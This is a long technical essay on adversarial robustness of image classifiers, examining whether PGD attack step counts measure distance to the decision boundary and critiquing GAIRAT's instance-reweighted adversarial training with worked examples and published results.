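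Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection, which they think limits the attack at small budgets. They also state that ten steps of 0.01 use up a budget of 0.30, but those steps cover only 0.10. A simpler explanation is that at larger budgets PGD stops well short of the limit, which FGSM reaches in one step. Ten steps can cover 0.30 only if α is at least 0.03. The results are consistent with this, since PGD was still weaker than FGSM with α = 0.02 (0.724) but stronger with α = 0.05 (0.679). Counting steps in this experiment with a small α would have given many vulnerable records the highest possible count.

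The loss function determines the direction of each step. Suppose the attack changes two pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and there are two rival classes, A and B. The true class's logit exceeds A's by $1 + 10\delta_1 + 10\delta_2$ and B's by $0.6 - 2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$. The boundary with A is $1/20 = 0.05$ away, and the boundary with B is $0.6/4 = 0.15$ away. Let α be 0.02 and ε be 0.2.

With the cross-entropy loss, A's much steeper slope determines the direction. Both pixels decrease, each step cuts the lead over A by 0.4, and the count is 3. An attack on the logit margin uses only the highest-scoring rival, B. It raises the first pixel and lowers the second, so each step cuts the lead over B by 0.08 and leaves the lead over A unchanged, and the count is 8. The picture is 0.05 from the boundary, but κ × α is 0.06 with cross-entropy and 0.16 with the logit margin. With different slopes,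 the logit margin could give the closer estimate.

The scale of the logits can matter even more, because PGD stalls when very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network with this problem at the usual budget. Its accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. After they divided its logits by a million, its accuracy under PGD was 12.9% with a step size of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step size of ε/2. An attack that does not depend on the scale reduced accuracy to 0.3%. Nearly every picture would have counted as guarded by step count before the division, and very few after it, although the boundary was the same.

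### Looking for the smallest change

An attack can also search for the smallest change that flips the label and return its size. Like a successful PGD run, this gives an upper bound on $d$, but the bound is in pixel units and the search is not limited to a fixed budget.

DeepFool's $\ell_\infty$ version is similar to PGD. For a two-class linear model, it moves the pixels in the same directions, but it sets the step length by dividing the logit gap by the $\ell_1$ norm of the gap's gradient. This step lands on the boundary, so its length is exactly $d$. PGD's sign function discards the size of the gradient, which one needs to convert a logit gap into a distance. DeepFool is also fairly fast. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed 0.22 and 1.1 seconds per picture for two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.05 and 0.18 seconds for the one-step method.

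For curved boundaries, DeepFool has the weakness that it stops at the first crossing it finds, even if a closer one exists. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2019 paper and later made part of AutoAttack, tries to correct this:

1. It approximates the boundaries as flat and picks the nearest one.
2. It moves to a point on that boundary that is a compromise between staying close to the current copy and staying close to the original picture.
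3. If the label has changed, it goes 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there.
4. At the end, it uses three more forward passes to shorten the best change along a straight line to the original.

FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not change its result. Croce and Hein compared FAB with other attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, average robust accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool, 46.07% under PGD with 100 restarts, and 45.47% under FAB with 100 restarts. DeepFool must therefore have overestimated many distances. On a subset of ImageNet, however, PGD gave a slightly lower robust accuracy than FAB (26.91% against 27.83%).

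Carlini and Wagner's attack takes much more computation because, for each picture, it has to find a good value of the constant $c$ that weights its penalty term. When they compared loss functions under the Euclidean norm, they searched for $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations, or 200,000 gradient steps per attack. The choice of loss changed the average distance they found by a factor of three, and cross-entropy did worst. The $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent tends to go back and forth between pixels. For this norm, they therefore penalise all changes above a threshold, which they lower by 10% after each success.

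In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Carlini and Wagner's attack found only slightly smaller distances than a simpler one. They also ran an iterative sign-gradient attack, essentially PGD, at different budgets and kept the smallest budget that worked. For CIFAR-10 images and an average choice of target class, the mean distance was 0.014 with this attack and 0.013 with their own, which was about ten times slower. PGD can thus estimate distance reasonably well if one varies the budget and ignores the number of steps.

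### Certified lower bounds

Showing that a picture is at least a certain distance from the boundary takes a proof about the network, called a certified lower bound, which no attack can provide. One simple kind limits how fast the logits can change. If the true class's logit exceeds another class's by $M$, and this gap can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere nearby, then the boundary between the two classes is at least $M/L$ away. For a linear classifier, $L$ is $\|w\|_1$ and the bound equals the true distance. For a deep network, $L$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, so the bound may be far below the true distance.

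*RDI* (2025), which proposes a different measure of robustness, describes certified bounds as often too conservative and hard to compute for large networks. Exact distances are even harder to compute. Croce and Hein note that mixed-integer programming can find them for some types of network, but that it requires too much computation for large, normally trained ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates the steepest slope from sampled gradients. Its score, CLEVER, needs no attack and works for ImageNet networks. But for some pictures the score is larger than the size of a change that an attack has already found, so it is not a true lower bound. *RDI* still lists CLEVER among the certified methods.

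### Why training uses a count

Adversarial training needs a new measurement each time it uses a picture, which rules out slow methods. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB with ten restarts took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. At that speed, measuring all 50,000 training pictures once would take about 17 hours, and doing so in each of 100 epochs would take 70 days. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) explain that iterative attacks can find smaller changes if they have more time, but adversarial training needs fast attacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 200 raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, with fewer than 1,000 images per model. Counting steps, in contrast, adds almost no computing time to an attack that training already runs.

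A training loop could get a better distance estimate with little extra computation. When PGD succeeds, a few forward passes along the line between the natural example and the misclassified copy, as in FAB's last stage, would locate a boundary crossing more precisely than the step count can. Another estimate is the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient at the natural example. With two classes, one can calculate this ratio from the first gradient of an attack that starts there, while more classes need one gradient per rival class. Some later methods use logit margins, which keep only the numerator. The ratio is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance, but unlike the step count, it can distinguish an image just outside the attack budget from one ten times as far away.

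## How reliable the count is in experiments

A direct test of the step count would measure the boundary distance of a few thousand pictures with a slow attack such as FAB, then check whether κ ranks them in the same order. The published evidence is less direct. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* includes plots of logits, Durgule compares three models, and Wang and colleagues give counterexamples. Several other papers study related scores, such as the loss on adversarial variants.

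### The logit plots

Each of GAIRAT's plots shows pictures from two classes, coloured by step count. The plots use the logits of a ResNet-18 saved at epoch 30 of ordinary adversarial training. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduced each picture's ten logits to two coordinates. Pictures with low counts cluster where the two classes meet. Some pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, overlap more than others, such as cats and ships.

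So pictures with small logit gaps tend to have low counts. But converting a logit gap into a distance in pixel values also requires a slope, meaning how fast the gap can shrink as the pixels change. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2 in each of two cat pictures. If the gap can shrink by 100 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance around one picture and by 400 around the other, the boundary is 0.02 (about 5/255) from the first and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) from the second. The two pictures could sit at the same point in the plot and have counts of 3 and 1 at the usual step size. Nearness in the plot would match nearness in pixel values only if the slope were about the same everywhere. The plots therefore show that two scores that take little compute, the logit gap and the count, roughly agree, but they don't compare either score with a measured distance.

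Compressing ten logits to two coordinates adds further distortion. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out that two-dimensional projections can put distant points on the same spot and change the distances between points, and that the original space cannot be recovered from the plot. They measure the boundary in the space of pixel values instead. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant, which supports GAIRAT's reasoning about smoothing. A step count should measure distance better when the boundary is flatter.

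### Comparing whole models by when they fail

Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, one without attacks and two with adversarial training, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each model, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 test pictures that the model classified correctly, and recorded the loss, the gradient and the first mistake during the attack.

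The two adversarially trained models had similar average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440), but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. In the histograms of steps-to-failure, the ordinary model mostly failed after one update, the model trained at 0.1 failed at many different steps, and the model trained at 0.2 had a large spike at the final step. Durgule concludes that failure times separate the models better than losses do.

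This comparison mixes two attack budgets. The losses and histograms come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two models have robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Models that are about equally robust would be expected to have similar losses. The gap of 60 percentage points appears only at ε = 0.2, and the study shows no loss curves for that budget. Its results therefore do not show that failure times reveal a difference that the average loss misses.

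The accuracies also fit poorly with the histograms. Dividing each model's robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by its accuracy on natural pictures suggests that about 85% of the correctly classified pictures survive the attack for the model trained at 0.1, and about 89% for the model trained at 0.2. Both histograms should then have a tall spike at the final step, but Durgule describes a "scattered distribution" for the model trained at 0.1.

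Even without these problems, the study would provide little evidence about κ as a score for individual pictures. The share of pictures that survive all 20 steps is the robust accuracy under that attack, so the histograms of two models with different robust accuracies must differ. That difference does not show whether, within one model, a picture that fails at step 3 is closer to the boundary than one that fails at step 9, and Durgule did not test this. The study also covers only one dataset and one small architecture.

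Durgule's gradient measurements are more useful here, because κ × α estimates distance well only if the attack keeps moving in roughly the same direction. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular. Early in the attack, the mean was 0.758 for the model trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained with a budget of 0.2. If the gradient's entries were roughly normally distributed, about 77% of pixels would keep their direction from one step to the next in the first model and about 56% in the second. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee a straight path, at least with random starts and budgets this far above 8/255.

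### A picture that ordinary PGD could not break

In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the image withstood 50 steps of ordinary PGD, and the loss stopped rising at about step 14. A modified attack broke the same image at about step 15.

The modified attack differs in two ways:

- It has momentum, so each move also includes 80% of the previous move. This can carry the attack past points where the gradient alone would leave it stuck.
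- It has a line search. At every step it looks for the step size that raises the loss most, between 4/255 and 6/255 for the first 15 steps and between 0 and 6/255 after that.

The step numbers are not comparable, because even the smallest early step is twice the usual 2/255. The first step is at least 4/255 and the second at least 7.2/255, so a pixel that starts at its natural value and keeps its direction reaches the usual limit of 8/255 on the second step instead of the fourth. The line search also needs extra forward passes to try out step sizes. The difference between 15 and 50 steps is therefore not very informative. The important result is that 50 steps of ordinary PGD failed to find a misclassified variant that existed within the budget.

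This single picture was chosen as an illustration and does not show how often such failures happen. Wang and colleagues do not propose the modified attack as a better way to count steps. It still depends on gradients, so its count would also depend on the path, and its steps vary in length, which makes their number hard to interpret.

Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that the attack's path matters more in adversarially trained networks. In their ordinary ResNet-50, a change of Euclidean length 0.25 crossed the boundary for 98 of the 100 pictures in the nearest direction they found and for 89 in the tenth, so an attack could stray far from the nearest direction and still find a boundary close by. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a change of length 1 crossed the boundary for 60 pictures in the nearest direction, 40 in the second and 19 in the tenth, so an attack that misses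 the nearest direction will often have to go much further. These results are for the Euclidean norm, and nobody seems to have repeated them for $\ell_\infty$.

### Vulnerable pictures at the cap

Wang and colleagues also plotted a histogram of step counts on CIFAR-10, capped at 10. They marked some images at the cap as vulnerable, although these should be the safest. They describe the proportion as low but argue that it matters because a training method that relies on the count will give these images too little weight.

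Results from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) allow a rough estimate of how many pictures this affects. The paper reports accuracy under several attacks for the best saved version of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The table shows what those accuracies imply for step counts on the test set.

| Test pictures | Share | Likely κ with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong without an attack | 16.25% | 0 |
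| Network right at first, wrong after 10 steps of PGD | 31.11% | 1 to 9 |
| Network still right after 10 steps of PGD | 52.64% | 10 |

The shares are a rough guide to κ, because random starts and repeated boundary crossings move some pictures between groups. But the count appears to distinguish between fewer than a third of the pictures. More than half share the top score, and κ does not rank the pictures within that group.

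Under AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 47.74%, which is 4.9 percentage points lower than under ten steps of PGD. At least one in eleven pictures at the cap therefore had an adversarial variant within the budget that the ten-step attack missed. The true number may be higher, because AutoAttack can miss variants too. Raising K would find only some of the missed variants, since 1,000 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy by just 1.4 points, to 51.22%.

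### Equal counts, different margins

Wang and colleagues also compared the count with a score of their own, the probabilistic margin (PM), which is the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the most likely other class. PM is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction, 0 on the boundary and negative for a mistake. They grouped CIFAR-10 training pictures by step count and plotted the range of PM on the natural pictures in each group.

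PM varied widely among examples with the same count, with many outliers, and the groups with high counts, such as 7 and 9, had much the same typical PM. If both scores measured the same thing, each group would cover a narrow range of PM, and the ranges would rise with the count. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the count is unstable.

The plot shows that the two scores disagree, but it can't show which one is wrong, because PM is not a distance either. In the two-pixel classifier, doubling the logits raises the PM of the cat picture at (0.8, 0.4) from 0.38 to 0.66 without moving the boundary. A network that is more confident about some kinds of picture than others could give a wide range of PM values to pictures that are equally far from the boundary.

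The similarity between counts of 7 and 9 is easier to interpret. By then most pixels have had time to reach the limit of the budget, and both counts give the same upper bound on the distance, so the difference between them is unlikely to mean much, whichever score one compares them with.

### Counts rise during training

GAIRAT recorded the mean and median κ of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at every epoch of ordinary adversarial training. The network was a ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 at epoch 30 and to 0.001 at epoch 60. The number of guarded pictures grew throughout training, with a sudden jump at epoch 30, when the learning rate first fell.

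The pictures were the same throughout, so their counts must depend on the network as well. Yet the same paper states that "Data points themselves are geometrically different regardless of DNN" (deep neural network), and treats κ under adversarial training as an approximate measure of this difference. Both can be true if training raises the counts but keeps the pictures in much the same order, though a mean and a median cannot show whether it does. GAIRAT also allows for the network's effect by ignoring the counts during the early epochs, on the grounds that they are less informative before the classifier has learned properly.

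The count on a training picture can rise without the network becoming more robust in general. After epoch 30, robust error on the test set rose while robust error on the training set kept falling, a pattern known as robust overfitting. In the ResNet-18 from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, test accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 52.64% for the best saved version to 44.92% at the end of training. A count of 10 late in training may therefore mean that the network has memorised the picture and slightly altered versions of it. The count might be lower for a very similar picture that the network had never seen.

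### Agreement across seeds, architectures and attacks

Training two networks from different random seeds and comparing their counts would show how much κ depends on the picture rather than on the network. Once the networks are trained, this would take fairly little compute, with one ten-step attack per picture on each. No published study appears to have compared κ across seeds, architectures or attacks. Similar studies of related scores suggest that the order of the pictures is fairly stable.

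The closest evidence again comes from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. It adversarially trained two networks of the same architecture from different seeds and ranked all training pictures by each network's loss on their adversarial variants. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.85, so, ignoring ties, the networks agreed on which of two pictures was harder for about 92% of all pairs. The paper reports a similar result for two networks with different architectures and concludes that hard examples are intrinsic to the dataset.

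Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion using each picture's adversarial loss, averaged over all epochs. A picture's difficulty score is the share of the training set with a higher average loss, so it is close to 0 for the hardest pictures and close to 1 for the easiest. They report that architecture and training length hardly affect the score, and treat it as a property of the picture for a given type of attack. Averaging over epochs removes much of the drift found in a count from a single epoch. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures were ambiguous or mislabelled. Such pictures can be easy to attack in every network without being informative about where the boundary should go.

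*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) compared attacks by the smallest perturbation each found that changes a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the sizes found by one-step FGSM and eight-step PGD was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.95 for three ordinary networks, a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. Attacks that work quite differently, including Carlini and Wagner's, had correlations with FGSM of between 0.82 and 0.95. The sizes themselves agreed much less. Raina and Gales call a picture robust if its smallest perturbation exceeds a threshold, and they had to lower this threshold from 0.39 to 0.10 when they switched from FGSM to PGD.

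Raina and Gales's results also suggest that different architectures share most of their attackable pictures. They used the three networks to train a detector for pictures that are attackable whatever the network, then tested it on a fourth network, a WideResNet, that was not used in training. In one of four tests, the targets were only the CIFAR-10 test pictures that were attackable for the WideResNet but for none of the other three. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are targets with the share of targets that are flagged. If a share $p$ of all pictures are targets, flagging every picture gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, so the best F1 over all thresholds is at least this high. The detector's best F1 on this test was 0.006, so at most about 0.3% of the pictures were attackable for the WideResNet alone.

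These results may not apply to κ. The adversarial loss and the perturbation size are continuous, so they still differ between pictures that would all score the maximum of 10. More than half of the pictures are tied at that cap and the rest are spread over a few whole numbers, so small changes in the decision boundary or the starting noise could reorder many of the counts below it. The perturbation sizes also come from networks without adversarial training. I expect step counts from two seeds to agree less well than adversarial losses do, but how much less is unknown.

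The number of pictures beyond a fixed distance from the boundary is much less stable than their order. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and changed only the seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within a given $\ell_\infty$ distance alters the prediction, on the same 100 test pictures for each network. At a distance of 0.007, the verifier succeeded for 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. Some of this variation may come from the verifier rather than the boundary, since it had only five minutes per picture and some networks may be easier to verify than others.

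When Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into two halves, networks with more verified pictures in one half also had more in the other, with a correlation above 0.96. The seed seems to have moved the boundary closer to or further from most pictures at once. Paiton and colleagues also trained MNIST networks from five seeds, with and without adversarial training, and found that the distance to the boundary varied less between seeds for the same picture than it did between pictures. The two results are compatible if a seed shifts all the distances but mostly preserves their order. On a dataset of Mars surface images, however, the correlation between Le and Cao's two halves was as low as 0.31, so the shift is not always uniform.

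Reweighting only requires κ to be accurate for the current network, because GAIRAT recomputes it each time an image comes up in training. Using counts from one network to select data for another requires the ranking of images by κ to carry over. A fixed cutoff, such as treating every image with κ of at least 8 as guarded, also requires the overall level of κ to carry over.

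## Turning the step count into training weights

GAIRAT multiplies the loss on each adversarial variant by a weight that falls as κ rises. The network then learns mostly from images that PGD can get misclassified in a few steps, and hardly at all from those that are still classified correctly after the whole attack. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* begins its argument for this weighting with the difficulty of fitting adversarial variants.

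### The capacity argument

Large networks have more capacity than ordinary training uses. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks could fit CIFAR-10 even with random labels.

Adversarial variants are much harder to fit than natural pictures. For the GAIRAT paper, Jingfeng Zhang's team trained ResNet-18 and networks of other sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and the networks hardly reached zero error on adversarial variants of their training pictures. Adding many more parameters lowered this error only by a small factor, and a slightly larger perturbation budget raised it considerably. At a budget of 16/255, even the error on natural training pictures hardly reached zero. The team concludes that a network should use its limited capacity on the examples that matter most for the decision boundary.

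The paper says variants take up so much capacity because of the volume of the neighbourhood that the network has to smooth around each picture. It gives this volume as $(1+\varepsilon)^{3072}$ for CIFAR-10, which is enormous. But the neighbourhood is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ it fills only about $10^{-3694}$ of the space of possible pictures. The squares around the points in the two-pixel example give a better explanation, because the boundary has to clear every corner, and a cube in 3,072 dimensions has $2^{3072}$ corners.

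It is also doubtful that the network runs out of capacity. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a wide network without explicit regularisation reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training pictures, both with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. With TRADES it did so even when the labels were random. Such a network can therefore fit the variants if it trains for long enough, a possibility the GAIRAT paper allows for. The 100-epoch experiments in that paper show that fitting them is slow. Limited training time is still a reason to choose which examples to learn first, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

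### Guarded examples and robust overfitting

The second argument concerns robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error under ten-step PGD. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The same thing happened on three other datasets, and on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

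Early stopping avoids most of the damage. It let plain adversarial training do as well as TRADES, which had a published error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues also tried regularisation and data augmentation, but neither did clearly better than early stopping. Papers on adversarial training therefore now report both the best saved version of a network and the last one.

The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to the growing number of guarded examples. The network already classifies the variants of these examples correctly, so training on them reinforces what it has learned, and there are so many of them that it learns little from the attackable ones. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021), by some of the same researchers, also reports that the share of attackable examples falls rapidly. To counter this, it adds new pictures, interpolated from existing ones, instead of changing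 the weights.

A later experiment partly supports this diagnosis. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed training examples according to the loss on their variants. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the small-loss examples, but not when they removed the large-loss ones. The small-loss examples are roughly the guarded ones, although the two groups may not be identical.

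Other results suggest the opposite, that hard examples should count for less. Liu and colleagues trained networks on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, training on a random 10,000 did, and adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 failed altogether. When they trained on the full dataset, the loss on the hardest pictures fell fastest late in training, while robust test error was rising. They note that GAIRAT's weights are the reverse of what their analysis recommends. Their own scheme gives hard examples less weight, and it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a fast form of adversarial training from 44.48% to 46.15%.

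In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same question by leaving examples out. They scored each picture's difficulty by adding up a network's mistakes on it during training.

| CIFAR-10 training set | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
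| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the examples did not hurt robustness, which suggests that the examples nearest the boundary are not the most useful ones. Lee and colleagues think that networks can only memorise these pictures. A network trained on the hardest 5,000 reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one that had never seen them scored 0%. On easy pictures, the network did well whether or not it had trained on them. Robust accuracy started to decline when they removed more than about the hardest 20%, so moderately hard examples seem to help.

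The hardest fifth probably consists largely of pictures with counts of 0 or close to it, since a network keeps getting these wrong. The pruning results are therefore evidence against giving the lowest counts the most weight. They are weaker evidence about pictures with counts of 3 or 4, which GAIRAT also favours.

The findings of Yu and colleagues are easier to reconcile with the other two than they seem. Most of the overfitting in their experiments came from examples whose loss had been larger and became small only after the learning rate fell. The network had therefore fitted examples that were hard for it at first, which is what Liu and colleagues blame for overfitting. GAIRAT lowers the weight of such an example once the network has fitted it, but until then the example's higher weight pushes the network to fit it.

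The link between overfitting and capacity is weaker still. Rice and colleagues found that changing the network's size did not eliminate robust overfitting. The GAIRAT paper reports that a small eight-layer network overfitted less than ResNet-18, although a shortage of capacity should have affected the small network more. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) offers an explanation that does not depend on the mix of examples. A high learning rate keeps training away from regions where the loss curves sharply as the network's parameters change. Once the rate falls, training can enter these regions, where the training loss keeps falling while robustness on new pictures gets worse.

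### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already weights some examples more than others. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size $1 - p_y$, which is six times as large for a picture with a true-class probability of 0.4 as for one with a probability of 0.9. It is not obvious why training would need another set of weights.

The GAIRAT paper's answer is the "blocking effect". Adversarial training minimises the largest loss that PGD can find, so the network learns to prevent large losses. This brings the losses on important and unimportant variants closer together, which makes their size a poorer guide to which examples matter. If the two probabilities above were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.9, the first picture would pull only 1.5 times as hard as the second. Explicit weights based on κ are meant to restore the difference.

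The paper does not measure the blocking effect, and later results suggest that it is at most partial. Yu and colleagues compared the losses on training variants at different budgets. With small budgets nearly all the losses were small, but larger budgets spread them out, leaving many small and many large. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, two networks trained with different seeds ranked training pictures by adversarial loss in much the same order, which also shows that the loss still separates examples. The step count might separate them more usefully, but showing that would need its own evidence.

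Giving more weight to difficult examples is an old idea, and most earlier methods measure difficulty by the model's own errors or loss:

- A support vector machine places its boundary using only the nearest examples, called support vectors. Removing any other example leaves the boundary where it was.
- AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers and raises the weight of each example that the latest one got wrong. Nock, Amid and Warmuth, in *Boosting with Tempered Exponential Measures*, describe it as giving harder examples higher probabilities.
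- Focal loss, from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. With γ = 2, the loss falls to a quarter of its value at a probability of 0.5 and to a hundredth at 0.9.

Focal loss is closest to GAIRAT in purpose. An object detector examines a huge number of image regions, most of which obviously contain no object, and together these easy regions dominate the gradient. The GAIRAT paper describes the same problem with guarded examples, but it measures difficulty by the number of attack steps.

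Some recent work on adversarial training still uses the size of the loss to set weights. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) presents WARDEN, which gives the highest-loss variants more weight because an ordinary average can give too little weight to rare but serious failures.

### The weighted objective

GAIRAT leaves the attack unchanged. For each natural example $x_i$, PGD still searches for the variant $\tilde{x}_i$ with the highest loss. Only the outer minimisation changes. If $L_i$ is the loss on that variant and $\omega_i$ is its weight, GAIRAT looks for the network parameters θ that solve

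$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\omega_1 L_1 + \dots + \omega_n L_n}{n}$$

The weights ω must be non-negative and average one over the training set. For examples that the network classifies correctly, the weight must not increase with distance from the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates this distance from the step count κ, so in practice the weight must not increase with κ.

The objective does not restrict the weights of natural examples that the network misclassifies. The paper discusses discarding those far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but the method keeps them and gives every misclassified example a large weight, including any with wrong labels.

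The algorithm normalises the weights within each batch of $m$ examples, not over the whole training set, and minimises

$$\frac{\omega_1 L_1 + \dots + \omega_m L_m}{\omega_1 + \dots + \omega_m}$$

An example's influence therefore depends on the rest of its batch. If all eight examples in a batch have a count of 10, each gets a weight of 1/8, as in ordinary adversarial training. If one has a count of 1 instead, it gets more than 99.99% of the total weight under the settings in the worked batch below.

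GAIRAT starts with a burn-in period in which every example has a weight of one, whatever its step count. This period lasted 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18, 60 of 120 for a larger network called WRN-32-10, and 75 of 100 for the TRADES version. In all three cases, the step counts began to affect the weights when the learning rate first fell, which is when robust overfitting usually begins.

### Three weight functions

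The GAIRAT paper calls the choice of the best weight function an open question and compares several that its team picked by trial. The main one uses the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\omega_{\tanh} = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

The other two are a sigmoid and a straight line:

$$\omega_{\text{sig}} = \sigma\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right), \qquad \omega_{\text{lin}} = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{K+1}$$

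Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and λ is a number that the user chooses.

The tanh function is a sigmoid too. Writing out the hyperbolic tangent gives

$$\frac{1+\tanh z}{2} = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2z}} = \sigma(2z)$$

and therefore

$$\omega_{\tanh} = \sigma\left(2\lambda + 10(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)$$

The tanh and sigmoid weights differ only in steepness. For the same λ, both equal one half at the same step count, which is 5 + λ when K = 10. Lowering λ by one then moves this midpoint down by one step.

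The tanh weights change much faster than the sigmoid weights away from the midpoint. With K = 10, each extra step divides the ratio $\omega/(1-\omega)$ by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ under the tanh function and by $e \approx 2.7$ under the sigmoid. For examples well above the midpoint, the weight itself falls by about the same factor per step.

As λ goes to infinity, all the weights approach one and GAIRAT becomes ordinary adversarial training. A very negative λ makes every weight tiny, but normalisation cancels the factor they share. For K = 10, the normalised weights are then proportional to $e^{-2\kappa}$, so lowering λ further makes almost no difference.

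### A batch of eight

Suppose eight examples have counts of 1, 3, 4, 5, 10, 10, 10 and 10. With λ = −1 and K = 10, the tanh function becomes $\sigma(8 - 2\kappa)$.

1. For the example with κ = 1, this is σ(6) = 0.998.
2. For κ = 3, 4 and 5, it gives σ(2) = 0.881, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(−2) = 0.119.
3. For each example with κ = 10, it gives σ(−12), or about 0.000006.
4. The eight values add up to 2.498, and dividing each by this total gives the final weights.

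The table compares them with the weights from the other functions.

| κ | Ordinary training | Linear | Sigmoid, λ = −1 | Tanh, λ = 0 | Tanh, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 (each of four) | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |

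With the tanh function and λ = −1, the four guarded examples have practically no effect on the update, and the examples with counts of 1 and 3 together have three quarters of the weight. The usual estimate of effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about three for this batch. The update is therefore about as noisy as an equally weighted average of three examples, even though PGD still has to run on all eight.

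The tanh weights also depend heavily on small differences in step count in the middle of the range. The example with κ = 4 has more than four times the weight of the one with κ = 5. Yet both counts give the same bound on the distance, and a random start can shift a count by a step or more, so much of this difference in weight may be noise.

The weights have the opposite problem at the cap, where all pictures with a count of 10, perhaps more than half of CIFAR-10, get the same negligible weight. The function also doesn't account for the need to keep guarded examples guarded. If the network becomes less robust on one and its count falls, its weight rises again, but only when the picture next comes up in training.

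### The FAT and TRADES versions

GAIR-FAT combines the weights with friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the model first misclassifies the example. It applies the weight to the loss on the adversarial example that this shortened attack produces, and otherwise works like GAIRAT.

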